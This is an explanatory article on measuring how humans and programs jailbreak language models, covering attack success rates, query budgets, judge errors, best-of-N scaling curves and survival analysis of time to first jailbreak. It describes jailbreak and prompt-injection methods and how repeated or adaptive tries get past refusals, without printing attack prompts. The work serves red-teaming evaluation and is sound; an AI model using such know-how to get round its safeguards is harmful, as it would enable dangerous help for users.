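# Query budgets, time and effort as measures of how human attackers jailbreak language models

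## Jailbreaks, attackers and the success rate

Companies that build chatbots on large language models train them to refuse some requests, such as those for help with making weapons or breaking into computers, and many add filters that screen messages and replies. A jailbreak is an input, or a series of inputs, that gets a model to give help its developer meant it to refuse. Developers and outside researchers look for jailbreaks by red-teaming, which means attacking a system with permission to find its weaknesses. They mostly report the results as an attack success rate (ASR), the share of trials that succeed.

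Prompt injection is a related attack, which Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, distinguish from jailbreaking by whose intent the attack defeats. In a jailbreak the user works against the model's developer, while in a prompt injection a third party works against the user by hiding instructions in material the model reads, such as an email or a web page. The instructions are meant to make the model leak private data, delete files or send messages the user never wanted. A jailbreaker can read each reply and adjust the next message, but someone who plants text on a web page may never learn what the model did with it.

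### Who attacks, and with what means

People attack language models for different reasons. Curious users may try a trick they have seen online and give up after a few messages. Contestants compete for prizes or a place on a leaderboard; Nasr and colleagues ran one such contest with more than 500 participants. Paid testers work for a developer, sometimes for weeks, and may know more about the safeguards than any outsider. Criminals want the answer itself, so a jailbreak that yields a vague or wrong answer is of little use to them.

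What these people can do depends first on their access to the model. An attacker with "white-box" access has the model's internal parameters and can compute gradients, which show how small changes to the input would move the output. A customer of a commercial chatbot can normally only send text, read the finished reply and try again. But anyone can download a model with public parameters and practise on it before turning to a closed model. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) tried this with an automated attack in *Risk Under Pressure*, and the prompts they carried over achieved 15% of goals on a second model within ten steps.

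Attackers also need to keep their access to the model. A provider can ban an account, and the attacker can then open or buy another, which takes time or money. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) describes in detail similar policing at Facebook, which filters spam through four layers. The first looks for automated behaviour, the second for fake or stolen accounts, and the third for activity unlike that of normal users. Only the fourth examines content, and most academic attacks target that layer. A blocked spammer usually cannot tell which layer was responsible, and Facebook may lower the rate limit of an account that is only suspicious.

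*CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) argues for limiting the number of queries (messages to the target model) in a test because attackers pay for queries and because repeated suspicious queries may attract attention. If chatbot providers ban accounts for such queries, each message carries a risk beyond its fee, and a test that gives the attacker an account that will never be banned leaves out that risk.

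Finally, attackers copy each other's methods. An expert may take days to find a method that works, but repeating it takes minutes once it is published, so one person's success can change what everyone else is able to do.

### Four success rates from one record

The term "attack success rate" is ambiguous about what counts as a trial. Suppose five people attack the same model. Each has the same four goals, and each goal is one harmful request that the model should refuse. In the invented figures below, each cell shows how many queries a person sent for a goal. A tick means that the last query succeeded, after which the person moved on.

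| Attacker | Goal 1 | Goal 2 | Goal 3 | Goal 4 | Queries | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 | 0 |
| Ben | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 40 | 0 |
| Cleo | 12 ✓ | 15 | 15 | 8 | 50 | 1 |
| Dan | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 | 0 |
| Eve | 25 | 14 ✓ | 22 ✓ | 9 ✓ | 70 | 3 |

The next table gives four success rates calculated from this record, and how each would change if Eve did not take part or if ten more people joined and did exactly what Ben did.

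| What counts as a trial | All five | Without Eve | With ten more Bens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each query | 4/200 = 2% | 1/130 = 0.8% | 4/600 = 0.7% |
| Each goal, counted separately for each person | 4/20 = 20% | 1/16 = 6% | 4/60 = 7% |
| Each attacker (success means at least one goal) | 2/5 = 40% | 1/4 = 25% | 2/15 = 13% |
| Each goal, pooled (success means anyone reached it) | 4/4 = 100% | 1/4 = 25% | 4/4 = 100% |

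The same 200 messages can therefore give an ASR of 2% or 100%. The four rates also depend differently on who takes part. Adding ten unsuccessful attackers would cut the first three by roughly two thirds but leave the pooled rate unchanged, because it cannot fall as a group grows. Removing Eve would cut the pooled rate by three quarters. The per-query rate also depends on when people stop. If Eve had sent one of her working prompts another fifty times and succeeded each time, the per-query rate would have risen from 2% to about 22%, while the other three would not have changed.

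Published studies mostly report the success rate per goal. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, object that the name "success rate" suggests a different measure, and that studies differ in how many tries they allow before counting a goal as a failure. They liken this to a medical trial that compares two-year survival under one treatment with three-year survival under another. Their main example is a 2023 comparison of two automated attacks on Llama 2, a model released that year. One attack scored 89% and the other 31%, but the first could use 392 responses per goal and the second only one.

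Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 plain requests, with no jailbreak, to a version of Llama 2. They sampled 50 replies to each request at a setting that makes replies more random, and 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. An earlier study had reported 31% for the same requests with one try each. The two studies used different judges, so the gap is not exact. Some of the requests were also hardly harmful (one asked for tips on using adult dating apps), which inflates both figures. Still, repeated tries alone probably account for much of the success that some studies credit to clever methods.

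In large tests, a program called a judge usually decides what counts as a success. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, used several judges to score one attack, which translates requests into less common languages. One judge, which passed any reply without a stock refusal phrase, counted 144 successes in 150 cases (96.0%). Another, a language model that rated how specific and convincing each reply was, counted 4 (2.7%). The researchers read 50 of the final replies from one target model and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. The lower figure looks more accurate here, although nobody checked the second judge against human labels, and the three target models were small.

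The distortion has a simple form when each goal gets one try. Let α be the true success rate, TPR the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and FPR the share of failures that it wrongly passes. On average the test will then report

ASR = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α).

Chouldechova and colleagues describe two systems that both fail half the time (α = 0.5), scored by a judge that is right 80% of the time on each. If the judge has a true positive rate of 0.90 and a false positive rate of 0.30 on the first system, the reported attack success rate is 60%. If those rates are 0.76 and 0.16 on the second, it is 46%. The second system then appears clearly safer, although both are equally easy to break.

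### Average case, worst case and the people in between

Underneath the choice of denominator is an older question about how hard the imagined attacker tries. Research on robustness, meaning how well a model holds up when its inputs change, has mostly worked at two extremes, as Rice, Bair and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness between the worst and average case*, observe. Let S be the set of all inputs an attacker may use, and let F(x) equal 1 if input x produces a failure and 0 if it does not. Then:

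- Average-case failure is the probability that F(x) = 1 when x comes at random from some distribution over S.
- Worst-case failure is the maximum of F(x) over all x in S. It equals 1 if even a single input works.

Average-case and worst-case measures of a model's robustness can give very different results. A model that fails on one input in a hundred million looks almost perfect on the average-case measure, but it fails the worst-case measure because at least one input makes it fail.

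Human attackers read a refusal, guess at the reason for it and change something, rather than drawing messages at random. They also run out of patience, money or accounts before they can search the whole of S. Let R(b) be the chance that a given attacker succeeds with a budget b of queries, hours or dollars. R rises as b grows, but only an attacker with unlimited means and a search that misses nothing is sure to reach the worst case.

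Mathematicians have also defined points between the extremes. Rice and colleagues propose a sliding scale, and Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, require a model to withstand most changes to an input instead of all of them. Both papers concern classifiers, programs that sort inputs into categories, and neither places human attackers on such a scale.

Researchers have been urged to find out who the attacker is since at least 2018, when Gilmer, Adams and colleagues published *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*. An adversarial example is an input designed to make a machine-learning model err. Most papers on defences at the time assumed an attacker who receives a random image and may alter it only very slightly. Gilmer and colleagues called such setups toy games. They looked for a real system in which an attacker would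 need the alteration to be invisible, and found no compelling one. A vandal could knock over a stop sign, for example, instead of subtly altering it so that a self-driving car misreads it, a danger that papers often cited. *Motivating the Rules of the Game* asked every paper on security to state what its attacker wants, knows and may do, and whether attacker and defender interact repeatedly, preferably based on a real system.

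Some successful attacks require few resources. Users of a phone app that decides whether a photo shows a hot dog fooled it with ordinary objects and a dachshund in costume, presumably without any training in machine learning. Drawing a random line across an image of a handwritten digit defeated a leading defence after a median of six queries. But attackers may also get very few attempts. A social network might ban someone at the first forbidden upload, and an attack that needs thousands of queries would then be no threat to it.

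Ian Goodfellow, one of the authors, added that it is usually too optimistic to assume that an attacker is never present and too pessimistic to assume that one always is. The paper reproduces a comparison in which one defence made more errors than an undefended model without an attacker, so it was worth using only if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time.

Four years later, Apruzzese and colleagues looked for evidence of real attacks. They obtained 9,174 web pages that a security company's phishing detector had found hard to classify in July 2022. They went through about half, until they had 100 that might be deliberate evasions. Among these were pages with cropped, blurred or stretched logos and altered company names, none of which requires gradients. However, the sample contains only pages the detector was unsure about, so it would not include any attack that fooled the detector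 completely. In slides for a talk on the work, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) repeated a remark they had heard from industry, "Real attackers guess", and conceded that they could not yet prove the claim in their title.

Their third case was a 2021 contest in which teams altered ten phishing pages to get them past seven detectors, with ties broken in favour of the team that used fewer queries. Four teams got every page past every detector, using 320, 343, 608 and 9,982 queries. The winning pair finished on the last of the contest's 42 days, while the third-placed entrant, working alone, finished on day 12. The fourth team probably automated its thousands of queries, which would have taken little human effort. Calendar days overstate the winners' labour, because they deliberately waited to see how others did, and they limited their queries because the rules rewarded it. Still, ranking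 the teams by time gives a different order from ranking them by queries, and Apruzzese and colleagues concluded that assessments of the resources an attack requires should include human time and expertise.

*Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* surveyed 271 practitioners. It found that all the kinds of attack researchers study are possible somewhere in industry, but that research often gives the attacker access to information that real attackers seldom have.

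All these cases involve images, spam or phishing. Nasr and colleagues note that simple algorithms proved far better than any human at finding attacks on image classifiers. But as of late 2025, skilled people working by trial and error still routinely beat the algorithms at attacking language models, which makes it harder to justify leaving human attackers out of a test.

### The competing measures

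Three measures take the attacker's limits into account. The first, often written ASR at k, is the share of goals an attacker reaches within k queries or attempts. The second is the time to the first jailbreak, measured in minutes, attempts or turns of conversation. The third is the number of hours skilled red-teamers need to find a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on all or most requests in a harmful domain.

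The alternative is to set no budget. Nasr and colleagues assume an attacker with ample computing power who knows the defence and adapts to it, because they want to know whether a defence works at all, rather than how much work it adds for an attacker. Ehghaghi and colleagues are concerned with the amount of work. They imagine one model that complies with a harmful request at once and another that complies only on the tenth try. A test that allows ten tries gives both an ASR of 100%, although the second took ten times the work. In classical computer security, the work needed to break a system is called the work factor, and a system is considered secure if that is more than an attacker can realistically do.

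The right measure of what human attackers do may depend on its purpose. A developer checking whether a new version of a model is harder to break than the last one needs a number that can be compared across tests. Someone deciding whether a determined criminal could get dangerous help from the model needs to know how many queries and how much time and effort that would take.

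## The case for success at a fixed number of queries

To compare two models by their ASR at k, a developer runs the same attack on both, allows k queries for each goal and counts the goals reached. Some studies count attempts instead, each of which may take several queries. The measure's advantages are mostly practical. A program can log every message, whereas records of hours spent depend on what testers remember to write down. Another laboratory can repeat the test with the same k on a different model. Providers also have some control over k, because they can limit how many messages an account sends.

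Another reason to limit queries, given in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, is the risk of detection. Menon and Cheng (2026) add in *Beyond Attack Success Rate* that only calls to the model carry this risk, not computation the attacker does elsewhere. They did not test any monitoring system, so we don't know how much each extra call increases the risk.

Allowing many queries also corrects for tests that stop too early. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* that safety tests usually allow only one or a few tries, although a real attacker can send requests in bulk until one works.

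### From one query to k

The calculation starts with a single goal. Suppose every query for it succeeds with the same chance p, whatever happened before. The chance that all k queries fail is (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Averaging over the goals in the test gives:

ASR at k = average over goals of [1 − (1 − p)^k]

A small chance of success per query becomes a large one over many queries. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that a goal with a 1% chance of being achieved on each query has about a 60% chance of being achieved within 90 queries. Within 392 queries, one attack's query budget in the Llama 2 comparison described earlier, the chance is 98%.

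Testers do not know p, so they send each goal n times and count the successes, c. They could simply put c/n in place of p, but on average this makes the model look safer than it is. A better method considers every way of picking k results from the n stored ones, and takes the share of picks that include at least one success:

estimate for one goal = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. If 2 of 10 queries succeeded, there are 252 ways to pick five results, and 56 of them contain no success. The estimate for k = 5 is therefore 78%, while the shortcut gives 67%. The method works only up to k = n, so finding the ASR at 10,000 queries requires either sending 10,000 queries per goal or fitting a curve and extending it.

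The stored results also have to come from different tries. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Depth, Not Breadth*, used this formula on 100 goals with 100 queries each, and found a fault in their own test. One of their attacks always sent the same text for a given goal, and they had set the target model to pick its most likely reply every time, so the hundred queries were in effect one query repeated. Reading the stored replies did not reveal the problem, because every reply was genuine. The researchers made the model's replies random, ran everything again, and now recommend routinely counting the distinct replies per goal.

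Their results also show that a success rate per query can be misleading. On one model, an attacker with 100 tries at each of 100 goals achieved 12 goals against a defence that stopped 99.8% of individual queries, and 10 against a defence that stopped 95.6%. The roughly 440 queries that got past the second defence were concentrated on those 10 goals, while the 20 or so that got past the first were spread over 12.

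### Why success grows slowly

How fast the ASR rises with k depends on how difficulty varies between goals. The invented example below compares a mixed test, where half the goals have p = 0.1 and half have p = 0.001, with a test where every goal has p = 0.05.

| Queries per goal (k) | Easy half (p = 0.1) | Hard half (p = 0.001) | Mixed test | All goals at p = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.1% | 5% | 5% |
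| 10 | 65% | 1% | 33% | 40% |
| 100 | almost 100% | 10% | 55% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 63% | 82% | 100% |

With one query per goal, the two tests give the same result. With 100, the attacker in the mixed test has reached just over half the goals, and the attacker in the other test has reached nearly all of them. In the mixed test, the attacker reaches the easy goals early, so later queries go to the harder ones. Among the goals not yet reached, the average chance of success per query drops from 5% at the start to 2.7% after ten queries and 0.1% after a hundred, although no individual goal has become harder.

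Real test sets contain goals at many levels of difficulty. Each tenfold increase in the number of queries, k, is then enough to reach the goals at roughly one more level, and the share of goals still unreached shrinks by a similar factor each time. The unreached share therefore follows a power law, proportional to k^(−α) for some exponent α. If all goals were equally hard, with each query succeeding with probability p, the unreached share would be (1 − p)^k, which falls much faster because it shrinks by a constant factor with every query.

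Feng and colleagues turn this into a forecasting method. They assume that p varies between goals according to a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 set by two parameters, α and β. For large k, the unreached share is then close to a constant times k^(−α), so the exponent depends on how many goals have p near zero. One of their simulations uses α = 0.4 and β = 4, which gives the average goal a 9% chance per query. With those values, about 26% of goals would remain unreached at k = 100, 11% at 1,000 and 4% at 10,000. The researchers estimate α and β from a few tries per goal, then calculate the ASR at a much larger k. They warn that the fitted values may change with a different set of goals or a different set-up.

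### Best-of-N and the shape of the curve

The best-known measurements of such a curve come from *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, December 2024), which tested models that have since been superseded. For each of 159 requests, a program sent up to 10,000 random variants, stopping when one produced a harmful reply. The researchers checked by hand every reply that the judge had flagged. On Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the ASR was 0.6% with a single unaltered query, 41% with 100 variants and 78% with 10,000. On OpenAI's GPT-4o, a run with 100 variants reached 50% and cost $9. Luck played a large part, because a prompt that had worked once produced a harmful reply only about 20% of the time when sent again.

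Hughes and colleagues fitted the curve

−log(ASR) = a × N^(−b),

where N is the number of variants and a and b are constants for each model. When the ASR is high, −log(ASR) almost equals the unreached share, so this is nearly the power law described above. Having fitted the curve to the first 1,000 variants, they forecast the ASR at up to ten times as many, and missed by 4.6 percentage points on average. The forecasts were consistently too low for the models that turned out easiest to break.

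Two 2026 papers disagree about how success grows as queries increase. Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, report slow, polynomial growth under plain repeated sampling, and exponential growth once the attacker injects adversarial text into the prompt. Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, doubts both the power law and the shift to exponential growth. Biroli sent 10,000 variants of each of 400 requests to two small open models. A power law has a fixed exponent, but the exponent Biroli measured rose from 0.1 at two variants to above 2 at somewhere between 100 and 1,000. Biroli explains the rise with a log-normal spread of difficulty, in which the logarithm of p follows a bell curve and fewer goals have a chance near zero than under a Beta distribution.

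Biroli attributes the exponential turn to the limited number of goals in the test. The mixed example above is a small-scale case. Once the easy half has been reached, every remaining goal has p = 0.001, so the unreached share is 0.5 × 0.999^k, which is an exponential. In a real test set, the hardest goal tends to remain after the others have been reached, and it dominates the curve from about 1/p queries onwards, where p is that goal's chance of success per query. Biroli checked this by recalculating the curve for random subsets of the requests, and the turn came later for larger subsets. This suggests that an exponential turn may depend more on the length of the list than on the model. Halder and colleagues attribute the change to the injected text, but that observation could fit either explanation, because text that raised the chance of success for every goal would also make the hardest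 goal dominate sooner.

The choice of curve matters most when extrapolating far beyond the data. Biroli's model used results from 100 variants per request to predict the unreached share at budgets of up to 10,000, and was accurate to within a factor of about 1.2. The Beta model was off by a factor of 1.7 on one target and almost 2 on the other. The choice of judge mattered even more. Granite Guardian, the judge behind most of the results, flagged 4.4% of one model's replies as harmful, while the classifier from the HarmBench test suite flagged 0.3%. Human reviewers agreed with 14% of Granite Guardian's flags and 79% of HarmBench's. The hardest goal began to dominate at around 100 variants when Granite Guardian was the judge, but the fitted model places that point near 20,000 with the HarmBench classifier.

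*Systematic Scaling Analysis of Jailbreak Attacks in Large Language Models* fits another curve, a saturating exponential, and plots success against the attacker's computing resources instead of queries. These disputes don't affect the ASR at any k the testers tried, because they can estimate it from stored results without fitting a curve.

### How the budget changes the conclusion

In *MT-JailBench*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested how much an attack's score depends on its budget. They ran five multi-turn attacks under two sets of rules. In the abundant setting, each attack kept the configuration from its original paper, with up to 50 interactions with the target. In the limited setting, all five had at most ten interactions and three retries per turn, and could not start over. The table gives the results on GPT-5, a 2025 model from OpenAI, with 159 goals. The last column counts a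 success only if three different judges agreed on it.

| Attack | Abundant, own judge | Limited, own judge | Limited, three judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of Attack | 81.1% | 45.9% | 11.3% |
| Foot-in-the-Door | 71.1% | 65.4% | 7.6% |
| X-Teaming | 56.6% | 31.8% | 25.2% |
| ActorBreaker | 35.2% | 15.1% | 10.7% |
| Crescendo | 24.1% | 24.8% | 18.3% |

The smaller query budget alone puts Foot-in-the-Door ahead of Chain of Attack, and Crescendo ahead of ActorBreaker. Crescendo succeeds almost as often with the smaller budget, while ActorBreaker loses more than half its successes. When the judging is also stricter, Crescendo moves from last place to second, and it ranks first on the three other models in the study. Someone choosing an attack for routine safety tests would make a different choice depending on which column they used.

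Nguyen and colleagues found an even sharper reversal when they tested 50 requests on one small model. Under the original rules, an attack called rewriting scored 64% and another called DeepInception scored 32%. Rewriting ran five separate searches of up to five revisions each, while DeepInception got one reply per request. The researchers then limited both to five replies per request by cutting rewriting to one search and giving DeepInception five tries. Rewriting fell to 16% and DeepInception rose to 66%. The experiment changed both the number of tries and their arrangement, and five revisions in one chain explore less than five fresh starts, so the results cannot show how much of the reversal came from the budget alone.

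Defences are sensitive to k too. Miah, Anika and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, trained a model to reason about where a conversation is heading before it answers, and attacked it with a program that works out its own strategies. They reported the ASR at three budgets:

| Attempts per goal | Llama 3.1 8B, undefended | With the TRACE defence |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 67.5% | 11.7% |
| 5 | 81.7% | 21.7% |
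| 10 | 90.8% | 38.3% |

The defence removes 83% of the successes at three attempts and 58% at ten. A reader who saw only the first figure would overestimate the defence.

A budget can also be too large to show a difference between attacks. In *Depth, Not Breadth*, two attacks on an undefended Llama model seemed about equally good, reaching 95% and 89% of goals with 100 queries each. But half of one attack's individual queries succeeded, compared with 11% of the other's. Testers can avoid this problem with little extra work by reporting success at several values of k, or the whole curve, since the stored results already include every smaller budget.

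### What else has to match

Equal budgets are not enough to make two success rates comparable. Chouldechova and colleagues treat an ASR, like a poll result, as an estimate of an underlying probability. They define that probability by a threat model, which consists of the criterion for success, the population of goals that the test goals represent, and the attacker's conditions, such as access and resources. Two rates can support a claim that one model is safer than another only if both estimate the same kind of probability, which a larger sample cannot ensure, and the tests measure it accurately.

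On this view, the number of tries is part of what a test measures, because the ASR at 1 and the ASR at 49 can change independently. Chouldechova and colleagues showed this on two Llama 2 models with 100 requests. They sampled 49 replies to each request at each of 49 settings, which mostly changed how random the replies were. The ASR at 1 stayed near 20% at all but the most random settings, while the ASR at 49 rose with randomness. More randomness lowered the chance of success for many requests and raised it slightly for others that had started near zero, so the average stayed about the same. A developer who looked only at the ASR at 1 would have concluded that the setting hardly mattered.

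The goals need the same scrutiny. The list of requests that included the question about dating apps also had ten on forbidden political activities. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that only one of the ten would clearly break OpenAI's policy if answered.

Success becomes harder to judge as k grows, because the judge has more chances to make a mistake. If a judge wrongly passes 1% of refusals at random, then over 100 tries per goal it will credit the attacker with 63% of the goals on which the model refused every time. Nguyen and colleagues saw something like this when they sent 50 unaltered requests to a Llama 2 model 100 times each. A judge that only looked for refusal phrases counted all 50 goals as reached. A stricter judge counted half, and one researcher, reading informally, estimated about 42%. *Depth, Not Breadth* reports a similar gap between harmful and useful replies. One attack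 reached 67 of 100 goals on a defended model, but only 24 if the reply had to contain specifics that someone could act on.

Chouldechova and colleagues do not apply these conditions to all red-teaming. Someone who only wants to show that a weakness exists needs only one jailbreak, whatever the budget. For comparisons, they found that readers can rarely correct for mismatched rates, because published studies often don't report how they computed them. Keeping a record of every query and reply would let others recalculate the ASR at a different k or with a different judge.

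### Charging for each query

Because ASR at k gives early and late successes the same credit, Menon and Cheng propose a score that takes something off for each extra call. For a goal that the attack reached after K further queries beyond the first, the score is

1 − c × (K/N)²,

where N is the most extra queries allowed and c sets the size of the penalty. A failed attack scores zero, and the final result is the average over all goals. Menon and Cheng set c to 0.2, so even the slowest success keeps 80% of its credit.

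They tried it on three small open models. GCG, which uses the model's gradients and ran for 250 steps, had its success rate fall from 54% to 45% on one of them. The success rate of PAIR, which revises its prompt up to 20 times, fell from 60% to 48% on another. A third attack used only one query per goal, and its success rate did not fall.

The score also has some weaknesses, which are visible in these numbers. PAIR lost exactly a fifth of its ASR on all three models, which is the maximum penalty. It used all 20 steps in these tests, so we can't tell from the discount how soon it could have succeeded. GCG lost only about 15%, even though that discount implies that a typical success took about 220 steps. The penalty depends on how much of its own allowance an attack uses, so using 20 steps out of 20 is penalized more than using 220 out of 250. A score of 48% could also mean that the attack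 reached 60% of goals slowly or 48% of them at once, so Menon and Cheng recommend publishing the plain ASR alongside the score.

Miah and colleagues instead calculate a cost per successful jailbreak:

cost per success = average budget spent per goal / ASR

The measure includes spending on failed goals, so it gives the average cost per success for an attacker who works through a long list of goals. Miah and colleagues divide this cost against a defended model by the cost against the undefended one. Their defence multiplied the cost by 3.1 to 122, depending on the attack.

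The highest figure is fragile because it comes from an attack that succeeded on only two of 120 goals under the defence, an ASR of 1.7%. An earlier version of the defence allowed three successes, an ASR of 2.5%, and had a multiplier of 83. With no successes, the multiplier would be infinite. Miah and colleagues also count turns for some attacks and whole attempts or rounds of search for others, so multipliers of 12 on one attack and 6 on another do not measure the same kind of work.

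The average number of queries per success also depends on when the attacker gives up. In the mixed test above, an attacker who allows one query per goal needs 20 queries per success. This rises to 25 with a limit of 10 queries, 96 with a limit of 100, and 394 with a limit of 1,000. The model is the same throughout, but a more persistent attacker wastes more queries on hard goals. If all goals had p = 0.05, the average would be 20 at any limit. The average also hides the difference between easy goals, which take about 10 queries per success, and hard ones, which take about 1,000. That difference matters to someone who wants help with one particular weapon and cannot switch to an easier request.

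None of these scores includes work the attacker does beyond querying the target model. Menon and Cheng count only calls to the target. PAIR needs a second language model to write its prompts, and that model's work isn't counted.

### People learn between tries

All the curves so far come from programs, and the formula for ASR at k assumes that each query is an independent draw with the same chance of success. That hardly fits a person, who may adjust after each refusal and send a much better fifth query than first. Biroli expects the fitted law to hold only where the attacker generates every variant independently in the same way, and excludes attacks that revise prompts in response to earlier results.

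If attempts are independent draws, an ASR at 1 of 5% implies an ASR at 10 of at most 40% on average, and less if some goals are harder than others. A higher figure would mean that later attempts were better than earlier ones. TRACE's results allow a rough check. Given 11.7% at three attempts, independent draws would reach at most 34% at ten, and the program reached 38.3%. The difference is about five goals out of 120, which could easily be chance. A result below the limit would not rule out learning either, because large differences in difficulty between goals can hide it.

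Defenders of the measure can reply that it never needed independent draws. Let h₁ be the chance of success on the first query, h₂ the chance on the second if the first failed, and so on. These chances are called hazards. For one attacker and one goal, the chance of success within k queries is

1 − (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂)…(1 − h_k),

and the ASR at k is the average of this over goals and attackers. If every hazard equals p, the expression reduces to the earlier formula. If the hazards rise, the ASR at k is still a perfectly good description of what happened.

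But the estimate from stored results no longer works, because it ignores the order of the queries. A person whose chance of success rises one point at a time, from 1% on the first query to 10% on the tenth, succeeds within five queries 14% of the time. A tester who shuffled the queries, giving each the average chance of 5.5%, would calculate about 25%. With adaptive attackers, the tester has to run complete attacks from the beginning and count how many have succeeded by the kth query. This is simple enough when the attacker is a program, but a person cannot forget what they learned from the last attack, so each fresh start at the same goal needs a new person.

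Several studies, including *MT-JailBench*, have put adaptive attacks on a fixed budget in this way. *Diagnose Before You Refine* (Tan, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) compared four automated attacks that revise their prompts after each reply, counting only the first ten queries for each of 100 goals. The attacks succeeded on 2% to 19% of goals against Claude Haiku 5.5, a small current model from Anthropic, 22% to 66% against Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, and 39% to 78% against OpenAI's older GPT-4.1 mini. The three models ranked in the same order under all four attacks. This is good evidence that a small fixed budget can rank models even when the attacker adapts, although the percentages depend heavily on the attack.

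Attackers also learn from one goal to the next. *Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) studies a program that can try up to five attacks on each goal, chosen from a library of 30 known attacks. Each attempt is a whole attack, which may need many queries. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.2, the program reached 36% of goals at the first attempt, 69% within three and 77% within five when it tried the attacks in order of their past success. When a language model chose the order for each goal, the figures were 39%, 74% and 79%. Some versions of the program also updated the order based on what had worked on earlier goals, which helped most when a new defence had made the old ranking unreliable. An attacker that learns this way has a different ASR at k on the fiftieth goal than on the first, so testers should report how much practice their attackers had before the count began.

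For human attackers, the useful values of k are probably small, because no one types 10,000 messages for each goal. But at k = 10, a test mostly measures how many of the goals are easy. The query count also leaves out any work done before or between messages. One person may send ten guesses in ten minutes, while another may spend a week reading about other people's jailbreaks and practising on an open model, then succeed with the first message. The second attack counts as one query, the lowest possible number, despite the week of preparation.

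## The case for time to the first jailbreak

A measure based on time can include that week of preparation. The main argument for using one is that few attackers set out to send a fixed number of queries, such as ten. They continue until a reply gives them what they want or they lose patience, so it is natural to ask how long a safeguard lasts.

Computer security researchers were studying how long break-ins take well before language models. Jonsson and Olovsson (1997), in *A quantitative model of the security intrusion process based on attacker behavior*, used data from intrusion experiments to suggest that attackers go through three phases. Successes are rare while attackers learn about the system, more frequent while they try standard attacks, and rare again when they have to invent new ones. In the standard phase, the times between breaches followed an exponential distribution, so the chance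 of a breach in the next hour did not depend on how long it had been since the last one. McQueen, Boyer and colleagues (2005), in *Time-to-Compromise Model for Cyber Risk Reduction Estimation*, later estimated the expected time to break into a system from its known vulnerabilities and the attacker's skill.

### Survival, hazard and censoring

Statisticians already have tools for this, which they mostly use to study deaths and machine failures. Let T be the time of an attacker's first success, in minutes or attempts. The survival function gives the chance that the attacker is still unsuccessful after time t:

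S(t) = P(T > t)

The hazard h from the last section is the chance that an attacker succeeds at a step, given no success so far. An attacker who is still unsuccessful after step t has failed at every step up to t, so S(t) is the product of 1 − h over those steps.

The survival function adds information to the ASR curve when attackers stop at different times. Someone who quits after 30 minutes might have succeeded at minute 31 or never, so the tester knows only that T is more than 30. Statisticians call this a censored observation. Leaving such attackers out makes the safeguard look weaker than it is, while assuming that they would never have succeeded can make it look stronger. If every attacker makes k attempts at every goal, the ASR at k is 1 − S(k), and the survival function adds nothing to the ASR curve.

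Automated tests produce censored observations too. *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (2025) describes prompts that might draw an unsafe reply once in a million tries. A tester who stops after ten tries will almost certainly learn only that the first failure comes after the tenth.

The Kaplan–Meier estimate counts each attacker for as long as that attacker keeps trying:

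estimated S(t) = product, over all success times tᵢ up to t, of (1 − dᵢ/nᵢ)

Here dᵢ is the number of attackers who succeed at time tᵢ, and nᵢ is the number still trying just before then. Suppose ten people attack a model. Four succeed, at 5, 10, 20 and 40 minutes, and six quit, at 15, 30, 30, 60, 60 and 60 minutes.

| Minute | Event | Still trying just before | Multiply by | Estimated share still unsuccessful |
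|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 succeeds | 10 | 9/10 | 90% |
| 10 | 1 succeeds | 9 | 8/9 | 80% |
| 15 | 1 quits | 8 | – | 80% |
| 20 | 1 succeeds | 7 | 6/7 | 69% |
| 30 | 2 quit | 6 | – | 69% |
| 40 | 1 succeeds | 4 | 3/4 | 51% |
| 60 | 3 quit | 3 | – | 51% |

The Kaplan–Meier estimate is that 51% of attackers are still unsuccessful at 60 minutes, so the estimated median time for all attackers is more than an hour. Counting only the four who succeeded gives a median of 15 minutes, which makes the safeguard look weaker. Ten attackers are too few to be sure that the overall median is more than an hour, since a standard 95% confidence interval around the 51% runs from about 14% to 80%.

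### Averages that leave out failed attackers

Several published tests report times only for the attackers who succeeded. *Gandalf the Red* (Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues, 2025) studies an online game in which players try to get a model to reveal a password. Each session ends when the player enters the password or quits, which is the kind of record survival analysis needs, but the paper instead reports the share of failed sessions and "attacks per exploit", the average number of attacks in successful sessions.

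On one of the hardest levels, 83% of sessions failed when OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini was guarding the password, and 58% failed with the older GPT-3.5-turbo. Successful sessions took an average of 2.0 attacks against GPT-4o-mini and 43.4 against GPT-3.5-turbo. Because attacks per exploit counts only successful sessions, it makes GPT-4o-mini look more than twenty times easier to beat, even though more sessions against it failed. On another level nobody succeeded, so the measure was undefined.

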